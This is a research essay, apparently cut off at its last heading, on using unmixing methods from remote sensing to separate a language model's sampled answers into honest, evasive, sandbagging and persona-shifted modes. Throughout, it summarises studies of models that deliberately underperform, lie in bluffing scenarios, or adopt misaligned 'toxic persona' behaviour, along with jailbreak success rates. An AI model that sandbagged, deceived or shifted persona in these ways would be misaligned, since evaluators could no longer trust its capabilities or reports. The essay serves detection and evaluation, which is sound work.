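# Recovering distinct behavioural modes from a language model's sampled outputs with unmixing methods

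## What does it mean to unmix a model's behaviour?

Unmixing methods use measurements of mixtures to identify the pure ingredients and their proportions. They are used mainly in remote sensing, where a single pixel of a satellite image often covers water, soil and trees. Large language models pose a similar problem. A model writes by drawing each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. Sometimes the answers differ in behaviour as well as wording. The model may answer honestly on one try, evade the question on the next, and on others do badly on purpose or speak as a different character. An evaluator wants to know which of these behaviours occur and how often.

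Suppose an evaluator asks a model the same factual question 100 times and gets 54 direct, correct answers, 26 vague ones and 20 wrong ones, for a score of 54%. On a second question, the model gives 54 correct answers, 10 vague ones and 36 wrong ones, so it scores 54% again. The evaluator can distinguish the two cases by counting each type of answer, but not from the score alone. Even with the counts, the evaluator still can't tell why the model answered wrongly, because the 20 wrong answers to the first question could be honest mistakes, deliberate ones, or some of each.

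Published scores lose information in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They got 22% and 24% of the questions right, but the first gave no specific answer to 52% and a wrong one to 26%, while the second abstained on 1% and was wrong on 75%. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how most leaderboards grade abstentions. They count them as failures, so "I don't know" and a confident falsehood both score zero. Accuracy also hides this difference between newer models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), another test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), but Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 54 to 46 on a net score that penalises wrong answers but not refusals.

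### Four behavioural modes

A behavioural mode is a way of responding that recurs across samples and has its own distribution of outputs. The four modes at issue are honest, evasive, sandbagging and persona-shifted. An observer can describe each one without looking inside the model.

An honest answer agrees with what the model believes. Because beliefs cannot be observed directly, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use the model's answer to a neutrally worded question as a proxy, provided that it stays consistent when they ask again. They then give the model a reason to say something else. Another language model, acting as a judge, classifies the position each reply takes, and a reply that contradicts the neutral answer counts as a lie. Honesty in this sense is different from accuracy, since a model that believes a wrong figure and reports it is honest but mistaken.

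An evasive answer takes no clear position. Ren and colleagues put phrases like "some people say" in this category and count them separately from lies. Evasion takes many forms. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found models that responded to users' unpopular opinions by engaging only with the least contested part of a post, rephrasing the opinion, or turning to the user's feelings. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which deals with political evasion, uses nine labels, including dodging the question, deflecting to a tangent and claiming ignorance.

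Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. Its visible sign is that the model gets questions wrong that it "readily" answers under control instructions, as *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) says of one such experiment. A single wrong answer on its own is not evidence of sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that an observer must therefore measure sandbagging against the model's true capability, which may be unknown.

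In the persona-shifted mode, the model stops answering as the assistant its developers trained it to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked models to play 275 roles and had a judge sort the replies into three grades. In the first, the model refuses the role; in the second, it takes on some of the role's traits but still identifies as an AI; in the third, it becomes the character and never mentions being an AI. Models also shift without being asked to. Lu and colleagues saw this in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, and *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models over long programming sessions, mostly in tone and in how the model describes itself.

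Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, produced a clear example of a mixed set of samples. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes, then sampled its answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers across the selected questions were malicious or otherwise misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined the internal activity of such models and tied the effect most strongly to a pattern they call a "toxic persona" feature. The misaligned answers are therefore a plausible case of the persona-shifted mode, although we can't tell from the 20% rate alone whether they form a separate kind.

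Sorting answers into piles is not enough, mainly because more than one mode can produce the same output. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for a researcher's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model could give those replies because it did not know the date and guessed, because it knew the date and was hiding it, or because it was playing a forgetful character. The first is the most natural explanation, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls it confabulation, meaning incompatible answers to one question for lack of knowledge. The reply "I don't know" is just as ambiguous.

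Correct answers are ambiguous as well. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on ten-option multiple-choice questions. Llama-3-8B responded mostly by favouring the middle letters, E and F, whatever the question was. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction to do badly raised its accuracy by almost 33 percentage points.

### From pixels to prompts

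A hyperspectral camera records light in hundreds or thousands of narrow wavelength bands, which gives every pixel a spectrum. Each material has a characteristic spectrum, so a pixel filled by one material is easy to identify. But most pixels cover enough ground to hold several materials, so their spectra are mixed. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues, 2012) defines unmixing as separating these mixed spectra into pure ones, called endmembers, and a set of fractions for each pixel, called abundances. In an example from *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues, 2023), a pixel is 20% water, 50% soil and 30% tree, so its brightness in any band is 0.2 times that of water plus 0.5 times that of soil plus 0.3 times that of tree.

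This simple averaging works when each ray of light meets only one material before reaching the sensor. The materials are separate on the ground, but the sensor combines their light because its resolution is too coarse to distinguish them. Averaging fails when light bounces between materials or when the materials are mixed grain by grain.

When unmixing is applied to a language model, a context replaces the pixel. The context is one prompt, or one batch of prompts under fixed conditions, and the evaluator repeatedly samples the model's responses to it. The spectrum becomes a response profile, a vector that summarises the samples, for example by the frequency of each answer type.

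| Remote sensing | A model's answers |
| --- | --- |
| Pixel | Context |
| Spectrum of the pixel | Response profile of the context |
| Material | Behavioural mode |
| Endmember: spectrum of a pure material | Endmember: response profile of a pure mode |
| Abundance: fraction of the pixel's area | Share: fraction of the context's samples |

The counterpart to the single-material condition is that each sample should come from one mode, so that the modes mix only when the evaluator adds up the counts. A reply that is half candid and half evasive is closer to the blended grains.

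### The linear mixing equation

In symbols, the model for one context is

$$x = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k m_k + \varepsilon, \qquad a_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k = 1.$$

Here $x$ is the context's response profile, a list of $d$ numbers, one for each answer type the evaluator distinguishes. $K$ is the number of modes. The vector $m_k$, also of length $d$, is the endmember of mode $k$, meaning the profile the evaluator would see if every sample came from that mode. The share $a_k$ is the fraction of samples that come from mode $k$. The two conditions require that no share is negative and that the shares add up to 1. The noise term $\varepsilon$ includes random variation from drawing a finite number of samples and anything the equation leaves out.

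Unmixing assumes that the endmembers stay the same across contexts, though their shares may change. This assumption may not hold, since an honest model makes more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones.

The two questions from the beginning show what the equation adds to the counts. Suppose that three modes are at work, with these endmembers (invented, like the counts):

| Mode | Correct | Vague | Wrong |
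| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evasive | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Sandbagging | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first question had the profile (0.54, 0.26, 0.20). If we ignore noise, the only shares that fit are 50% honest, 20% evasive and 30% sandbagging; for the correct answers, for instance, 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54. The second profile, (0.54, 0.10, 0.36), corresponds to 35% honest, no evasion and 65% sandbagging. So the model underperformed on purpose more than twice as often in the second context as in the first, even though its score was the same in both.

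The shares also differ from the raw counts. On the first question, 30 samples came from the sandbagging mode but only 20 answers were wrong, because that mode still gets 40% of its answers right. We would expect 15 of the 20 wrong answers to be deliberate and five to be honest errors, but the method can't be used to identify which are which.

Geometrically, the endmembers of two modes are two points, and every noiseless mixture lies on the straight segment between them. Its position on the segment gives the shares. The second question above lies 65% of the way from the honest endmember to the sandbagging one. A third mode turns the segment into a triangle with a pure mode at each corner. Contexts that mix all three modes fall inside the triangle, like the first question, and contexts in which one mode is absent fall on the side opposite its corner. In general, this figure is called a simplex,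 which is the set of all weighted averages of its corners, where no corner is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to one. Four modes make a tetrahedron, which requires at least four answer types, because three frequencies that add up to one can vary in only two dimensions. To find the persona-shifted mode as well as the other three, an evaluator therefore has to record something besides whether a reply is correct, vague or wrong, such as whether it is still written in the voice of an AI.

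The example gave the corners, but in practice the evaluator has only the profiles and must infer the corners and the shares together. One context is not enough, because any number of triangles fit around a single point. The profiles of many contexts that mix the same modes in different shares form a cloud of points, and unmixing algorithms use the shape of that cloud to look for the corners.

### How unmixing differs from clustering and classification

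Clustering also looks for unlabelled groups, but it usually puts each item into exactly one group and describes the group by its centre. Suppose a few hundred contexts all mix the honest and sandbagging modes from the table, with shares between 30% and 70%. With one group, a clustering method would put the centre near the middle, at about 60% correct, 10% vague and 30% wrong, which is a profile that neither mode produces. With two groups, it would split the contexts in half and report two centres, each still a mixture of the two modes. Unmixing treats each context as a blend and looks for the pure modes, whose profiles are the ends of the line segment along which the contexts lie.

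*A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) contrasts clustering, which finds typical representatives, with archetypal analysis, a relative of unmixing that dates from 1994 and finds extreme ones. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since fuzzy clustering lets an item belong to several groups in degrees. An evaluator could also cluster the individual answers rather than the contexts. That may well work when the modes sound different, but it helps less when an honest mistake and a deliberate one are worded identically.

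Supervised classification starts from categories chosen in advance. The judge in the MASK benchmark can label a reply as honest, evasive or a lie, but it cannot identify a kind of behaviour it has no label for. Similarly, in remote sensing, Rasti and colleagues distinguish supervised unmixing, where the analyst knows the endmembers and estimates only the abundances, from blind unmixing, which estimates both at once. Blind unmixing is more relevant to a model whose modes are unknown. It still needs a judge or some other way to code the answers, but the judge's categories are only the axes of measurement. The modes are patterns across those axes, and the analyst doesn't have to name them in advance.

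### What an evaluator would gain

The prize is a list of modes that nobody specified in advance, together with the share of each in every context. Cacioli's experiment is a good illustration of why that would be worth having. The study borrowed its logic from clinical tests for people who feign impairment. Someone who truly does not know the answers scores at chance, and someone who scores below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell significantly below chance under the instruction to underperform. What gave Llama-3-8B away was its letters, with 31.8% of answers on E and 26.1% on F, after a nearly even spread under honest instructions. Cacioli had been looking for a different signature and found this one in exploratory analysis. If the response profile had been the frequency of each letter, and the contexts had mixed honest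 and sandbagging runs in varying shares, a preference for E and F is the sort of corner that unmixing could in principle have turned up. (The model ran without random sampling in the main experiment, so a context here would have to be a batch of questions.)

Unmixing recovers a profile, though, without identifying the behaviour behind it. A corner at E and F could equally reflect a formatting quirk, so the evaluator needs outside evidence, such as what the model was told, before calling it sandbagging.

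The method also leaves the analyst to decide what counts as pure. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues give the example of a brick pavement with mortar between the bricks and two kinds of plant in the cracks. Mortar needs its own endmember only if someone needs to measure it, and the two plants count as one endmember or two depending on whether one of them is an invasive weed. The same choice arises with evasion. Someone auditing a model for candour may be content with a single evasive mode, while someone studying how it treats distressed users may want a separate mode for answers that turn to the user's feelings. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of unmixing on the honest, evasive, sandbagging and persona-shifted modes, so the case for it rests on theorems and on experiments with related methods.

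## Do a model's repeated answers come from distinct modes?

The linear mixing equation assumes that a context's samples come from a few distinct modes. A good fit is not evidence of this, because any set of frequencies can be written as a mixture. Suppose a model refuses a request in 60% of samples and complies in 40%. These figures could come from a mode that always refuses, with a 60% share, and another that always complies. They could also come from an even mixture of a mode that refuses 80% of the time and one that refuses 40% of the time, or from a single process that refuses 60% of the time. To choose between these explanations, the evaluator needs to know something about how the model produces individual responses. Most of the relevant experiments concern refusals of harmful requests, where the behaviour is fairly easy to score.

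### A decomposition that always exists

The picture of a language model as a mixture of behaviours goes back to the time when users were getting ChatGPT to misbehave by asking it to play a malicious character. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, put it into symbols. They wrote the probability that a model gives to any text as

$$P = \alpha P_0 + (1-\alpha) P_1,$$

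where $P_0$ is a badly behaved component, $P_1$ is a well-behaved one and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad one. To get there, they treated the model as a sum over the sources of its training data, some more polite than others, and collected the sources into two groups. If every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, the model's average score is the weighted average of the two components' scores. So unless the two score the same, one of them behaves better than the model as a whole and the other behaves worse.

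A prompt changes the weights. After a prompt $s$, the weight of the bad component is

$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\alpha P_0(s)}{\alpha P_0(s) + (1-\alpha) P_1(s)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1% and the prompt is 1,000 times as likely under $P_0$ as under $P_1$, the weight on $P_0$ rises to about 91%. Wolf and colleagues used this reweighting to prove that, for any nonzero $\alpha$, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour if the two components differ enough.

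The split described by Wolf and colleagues looks promising for unmixing, since different contexts contain the same components in different shares. But unmixing needs endmembers that stay the same, and the prompt changes the components too, because each one then gives the probability of a reply to that particular prompt. Wolf and colleagues also note that any distribution can be split this way, so writing down the split doesn't show that the model contains two separate processes. They did find that the internal representations of LLaMA models cluster by whether an input shows good or bad behaviour, but that finding concerns text the model reads, not the answers it samples.

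### How often the behaviour changes between samples

Unmixing within a context requires a model to react to the same prompt in more than one way. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as refuse, partial or comply. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the responses did not all receive the same label.

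Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. On one unstable prompt, which asked for a copyrighted passage, the model refused 10 times, partly complied 7 times and fully complied 3 times. Copyright requests were much less stable than those in any other category. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

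Unmixing requires samples from one context, and the 20 runs don't quite qualify because their temperature varied. With the temperature held at 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts still got mixed labels from only five seeds, so pooling the temperatures doesn't explain most of the instability. Some of it comes from the judge. Larsen found that at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five character-for-character identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the judge still labelled nine of those sets inconsistently.

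### Is "partial" a mode or a blend?

The partial label matters because it is the closest label in these data to the evasive mode. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models. The judges agreed on 89% of them, with a Cohen's κ of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the agreement was on refusals. Of the 3,954 responses that Claude labelled partial, Llama labelled fewer than half as partial and 1,580 as refusals.

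On average across the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the figure fell to 11.4%, so more than half of the unstable prompts had moved only between refusing and partly complying. An evaluator who treats "partial" as a corner of the simplex is therefore relying on a category whose boundary differs between two judges.

Researchers also disagree on what partial refusal or partial compliance means. The judge's instructions in *ALTSTEER* (2026) define partial refusal as any combination of refusal and compliance, and give the example of a reply that calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then lists ways to do it. Such a reply blends two behaviours. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) treats partial compliance as a separate strategy of giving general information that the user can't act on, without stating a refusal. That sounds much more like an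 evasive mode. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) offers some support for separating evasion from refusal, since none of the 16 models it covers hedged when refusing, though they may have hedged in answers that its taxonomy counts as compliant.

The labels can't show whether partial answers are a distinct mode, because a judge who gives each response a single label will give a blend of refusing and answering the same label as a pure evasion. The counts could also arise without a partial mode. Suppose the model decides separately in each half of its response whether to refuse, and the judge writes "partial" when the model refuses in only one half. If the chance of refusing is 67.5% in each half, we'd expect about 9 refusals, 9 partial answers and 2 full ones in 20 samples, which is close to the 10, 7 and 3 that Larsen observed for the copyrighted passage. Another of Larsen's examples, a request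 for harmful instructions, produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. With a 37.5% chance of refusing in each half, we'd expect 2.8, 9.4 and 7.8.

I wouldn't be surprised if other explanations fit two examples equally well, including one with a genuine third mode. But this version of the blend can be tested, because two independent halves can't disagree more than half the time on average. If a prompt produced partial answers in 18 of 20 samples, that would be strong evidence against it.

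### Three explanations for the same frequencies

A split between two modes is one of several possible explanations for why a model's answers vary. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 40% of samples. An early step might settle whether the model refuses or complies, and so govern the rest of the response. The response might instead start without favouring either outcome and gradually move towards one. Or each step might be drawn independently, with no influence on the next.

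Independent draws can look like a mode. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system will trade and deny it in a quarter of its runs. An evaluator who looked only at the outputs might report a deceptive mode with a share of 25%, although the system never favours a lie because it would mislead someone. The evaluator can catch this error by checking whether trading and denying occur together more often than the product of their separate rates, as they would with a deceptive mode. With independent coins, the joint rate is just that product, 0.5 × 0.5.

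As Shkolnikov points out, the text so far determines the internal state of a standard language model with fixed parameters. All samples from one prompt are therefore in the same state until a random draw makes their texts differ, so the model cannot pick a different mode for each sample before it writes anything. The choice has to happen in the text itself. The user may still not see it, because many models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that may be hidden, before they answer.

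*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models could keep a choice in mind without writing it down. Each model was told to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each. If a model had picked a number and answered honestly, its rates of saying yes to the ten questions would add up to one. For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, because they almost always said no to every number. A few models came close to one, but this is weak evidence that they had picked a number, since one version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) had already used the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot starts with a range of possible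 objects or roles, which its later answers narrow down, rather than committing to one.

Shkolnikov's argument is compatible with a result that seems to contradict it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained to predict whether the model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. At that point, the activity it reads is the same for every sample from the prompt, so the probe can detect that a prompt strongly favours one behaviour, but it can't predict which behaviour a given sample will show when the prompt produces both.

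Prefix resampling is a better way to tell the three explanations apart. The evaluator keeps the beginning of one response, lets the model finish it many times and records each outcome. For a reasoning model, the judge should see only the final answer, so that a refusal already written into the prefix doesn't count. The table gives invented figures for the chance of a refusal when the prefix comes from a chain of thought that led to a refusal.

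| Explanation | Prompt only | First quarter of the chain | Half | Three quarters | Whole chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early choice | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drift | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Independent draws | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three rows start at 40%, which is all that an ordinary evaluation measures.

### Fixing the chain of thought

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ran an experiment that compares the two ends of this table. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five benchmarks, added 500 borderline ones for this comparison, and tested four open reasoning models. Each model wrote five separate chains of thought per prompt and five final answers per chain. A judge who saw only the prompt and the answer scored compliance from 0 to 1.

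The authors then calculated the standard deviation of the scores in two ways. They took all the answers to a prompt together, up to 25 of them, and they also took each chain's five answers separately and averaged the results. If one chain always led to a refusal and another always to full compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 for the prompt and zero within each chain. These are the averages across prompts:

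| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from the same chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall would appear even if the chains made no difference, because a set of five answers often misses a rare exception that shows up among 25. If every answer had a 4% chance of differing from the rest, whatever the chain, the average standard deviation would drop from about 0.15 to 0.075. So the halving in the two DeepSeek models is weaker evidence than it looks. But for yes-or-no outcomes, this effect can reduce the average by a factor of at most about 2.5, and GPT-OSS-20B's average fell by a factor of about 15. Its average starts low because the model refuses most of the prompts, but the outcome is almost certain once the model has written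 its reasoning.

Individual prompts give stronger evidence than the averages. Every model had some prompts where the standard deviation was near 0.5 overall but near zero within each chain. If a model refused such a prompt half the time regardless of the chain, the five answers from one chain would all agree one time in 16, and this would happen in all five chains for about one prompt in a million. Independent draws therefore can't account for these cases. The design is powerful because several answers share each chain, and theorems about repeated draws from the same hidden mode rely on the same kind of grouping.

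### When the model commits

To find where in the chain the outcome is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these prompts for each of two models, cut the chains into sentences and sampled ten completions from each prefix. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of outcomes narrowed sharply early on, often after the first sentence. On a request about identity theft, chains that opened by trying to figure out how someone "might commit" the crime led to compliance, with an average score of 0.98 over 15 completions. Chains that opened by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it scored zero. The outcome on this prompt was largely decided early, by what looks like chance differences in phrasing, though another opening scored 0.18, with both refusals and compliance among its completions.

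In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread shrank gradually over the chain, which looks more like drift. However, an average over many chains would also look gradual if each chain switched suddenly at a different point. The individual chains that Yamaguchi and colleagues show do change gradually. But with ten completions per prefix, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a sudden switch could be hard to see.

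*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced the technique of resampling at every word, and reported that a single word could suddenly make GPT-3.5 very likely to give a particular answer. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, using hundreds of completions per position. These larger samples showed that much of the apparent jitter in the answer probabilities was sampling noise. The chance of each answer stayed flat or moved slowly over long stretches, separated by a few abrupt changes. A single response can therefore contain both gradual drift and abrupt shifts between answers.

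When a model commits to a course of action seems to depend on what it is deciding as well as on the model. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, put four reasoning models in situations where lying is advantageous, such as a card game with bluffing or the sale of a used car with hidden defects. The same starting position often led to both honest and deceptive runs. Using 50 completions per prefix, they looked for sentences that raised the chance of deception by more than 30 percentage points. They found one in 58% of the deceptive runs of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but in only 16% of those of GPT-OSS-20B. The remaining runs did not necessarily drift into deception, because a run that is already likely to end in deception has no room for such a jump. On average, these sentences came between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which often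 settled whether to refuse in its opening sentence, the average was 58%.

Probes can also suggest late commitment, but their results are harder to interpret. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe of a model's activity could barely predict its decision through the first three quarters of the reasoning. It scored between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was about the same as a prediction from the text alone. At the end, it reached 0.976. The jump could mark the moment of decision, or the probe could have been picking up words the model was about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) documents such cases, in which a probe placed just before the model mentions a candidate answer recovers that candidate far better than the final answer. Resampling avoids this problem because it measures what the model goes on to do.

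Unmixing can still work when a model commits to a mode late, because the method only requires each finished response to belong to one mode. GPT-OSS-20B's refusals meet this condition, even though the model seems to commit to refusing gradually. A response fails the condition if it ends before the model has committed to a mode, or if it switches modes after the answer has begun.

### From commitment to a small number of modes

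Even when the chain makes the outcome nearly certain, a hundred chains could lead to a hundred different kinds of answer, so full commitment wouldn't show that there are only a few modes. A mode has to recur, so responses that share one feature should tend to share others too. For instance, refusals from different chains might have the same tone and give the same reasons, which a single compliance score can't reveal.

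Plots of the responses can also mislead. An earlier paper asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The original plot projected the responses onto two dimensions, which captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data. Three clustering methods all found more than two groups. When a language model labelled the metaphors directly, 80.5% of the responses used the river and 13.6% the weaver, and the rest used many rarer metaphors, such as pickpockets and glaciers. In a shared set of responses from the original study, only 3.3% used weaving. These are modes of content rather than behaviour, but an evaluator who looks for honest and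 evasive clusters on a similar plot could make the same mistake. A dominant behaviour with many rare variants is also a poor match for a simplex with three or four corners.

The persona-shifted mode may be several modes. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of one model on six kinds of narrowly harmful data, including the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful output but identified as aligned AI systems. Both kinds would fall at the same corner if the response profile recorded only whether an answer was harmful. They would separate if the evaluator also asked each model to describe itself.

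## Which measurements of the answers mix linearly?

Even if every finished response comes from a single mode, whether the response profiles obey the mixing equation depends on what the evaluator measures. Frequencies and averages obey it exactly, but medians, ratios and several other common statistics don't.

### Frequencies and averages

Let $Y$ be a response in context $c$, and let $Z$ be the hidden mode behind it. Let $A$ be any category that an evaluator might count, such as replies that contain an apology. Every reply in $A$ comes from one of the $K$ modes, so the probability of $A$ is a sum over the modes:

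$$P_c(Y \in A) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_c(Z = k)\, P(Y \in A \mid Z = k).$$

This is the law of total probability. The first factor is the share of mode $k$ in the context, and the second is the entry for $A$ in that mode's endmember. The equation is exact for any category and for any number of categories at once, whether or not they overlap. Counted frequencies differ from these probabilities only by sampling noise.

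The same argument covers numerical features. Let $\varphi$ be any fixed rule that turns a response into a number or a list of numbers. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_c[\varphi(Y)] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, \mathbb{E}[\varphi(Y) \mid Z = k],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. If honest answers average 40 words and evasive ones 120, a context with a 25% evasive share averages 60. The rule can also be an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average embedding of a context's responses is the share-weighted average of the modes' average embeddings.

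### Statistics that break the equation

Medians do not mix linearly. If every honest answer has exactly 40 words and every evasive one exactly 120, the median stays at 40 until the evasive share passes one half, and then jumps to 120. The standard deviations that Yamaguchi and colleagues used do not mix linearly either, since two modes that each have a standard deviation of zero can have a large one when mixed.

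Ratios generally don't mix linearly, which is easier to overlook because many published scores are ratios. One example is accuracy among the answers that commit to a position, calculated here for the invented endmembers from the first table of modes. The sandbagging mode is correct in 40% of samples and wrong in 50%, so its accuracy is 44%. The evasive mode is correct in 10% and never wrong, so its accuracy is 100%. An even mixture of the two is correct in 25% of samples and wrong in 25%, so its accuracy is 50%, well below the 72% average of the two modes' scores. The mixture's accuracy is close to the sandbagging mode's because that mode produces nine tenths of the committed answers. An evaluator can avoid the problem by recording the frequencies of correct and wrong answers separately, since each mixes linearly, and dividing only at the end.

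Linear mixing can also fail when a single response blends two modes. A reply that refuses in its first paragraph and complies in its second has no single value of $Z$, so the derivation doesn't apply. Its embedding also need not be the average of its two paragraphs' embeddings, because the embedding model computes one list of numbers from the whole text. Averaging the embeddings of 100 such replies gives a good estimate of the mean for blended replies, but that mean may lie far from the line between the means for pure refusals and pure compliance. The evaluator can treat the blend as its own mode, or split the replies into pieces and measure those.

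### The same modes in different shares

In the first equation, the share depends on the context $c$, but the endmember does not. This condition is the easiest to miss. If the honest mode had the profile (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) on hard questions, a completely honest context would look like an even mixture of the honest and sandbagging modes from the table.

Roberts, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift*, studied this setting for machine learning in general: unlabelled data comes from several sources, and each hidden class looks the same in every source but is more common in some than in others. In their example, a naturalist finds that the numbers of caterpillars and butterflies rise and fall together from place to place, and could conclude that the two belong together, however different they look. Similarly, unmixing could group vague answers with a certain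 kind of wrong answer if both become more frequent in the same contexts.

Roberts and colleagues showed that, for data with finitely many possible values, the problem is identical to topic modelling, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word frequencies. Contexts correspond to documents, modes to topics and answer types to words. They assume that there are at least as many contexts as modes and that no mode's shares across contexts are a weighted combination of the other modes' shares.

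Even a large set of contexts can fail this second requirement. If the evasive mode is always half as common as the sandbagging mode, all the profiles lie on the segment from the honest endmember to the point (0.30, 0.37, 0.33). An analyst would see two modes, and the profile of the second would match no real mode.

A single prompt yields only one point, however often the evaluator samples it. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 only makes the estimate of that point more precise. Splitting the 10,000 samples into 100 batches doesn't help, because all the batches have the same underlying shares and differ only by chance.

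### Building the contexts

An evaluator therefore needs to vary something that changes the modes' shares without changing the modes themselves. Paraphrasing a question is probably least likely to change the modes, since its difficulty stays about the same, but it may hardly change the shares either.

System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message, can change them a lot. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) gave one small model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts and sent each version the same 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 30 refusal phrases and wasn't nearly empty. The success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. But some system prompts set a tone, a persona or an output format. A system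 prompt that demands a formal tone changes the wording of both honest and evasive answers, so it moves the endmembers of any profile that records style. If the profile records only whether the model refused, the change of tone may do no harm.

Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Helm and colleagues also placed a single harmful request and its refusal before each new prompt, choosing the example that protected each model best. On 100 harmless prompts, average compliance fell from 73% to 41%. An evaluator could use this to vary the share of refusals, but the model might copy the example's wording, which would change what its refusals look like.

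Test framing means telling the model whether an answer will count, or what will follow from a high score. It affects sandbagging most directly. However, a model that has a reason to fail may fail differently from one told to fail. The preference for the letters E and F that Cacioli found came from explicit instructions to underperform, and might not appear without them.

Random batches of test items from one pool keep the modes stable, but the modes' shares are nearly the same in every batch. Sorting the items by topic can make the shares very different, as Larsen's unstable copyright prompts and stable self-harm prompts suggest, but the topics also differ in content and difficulty.

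A reasonable compromise is to use the same items in every context and change only the framing. The honest endmember can still change if the framing affects some items more than others, so the evaluator should check for this. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the honest mode gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. If a new framing makes the model sandbag on the hard items only, all the remaining honest answers are to easy items, and the accuracy of the honest endmember rises to 90%.

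### What judge errors do to the corners

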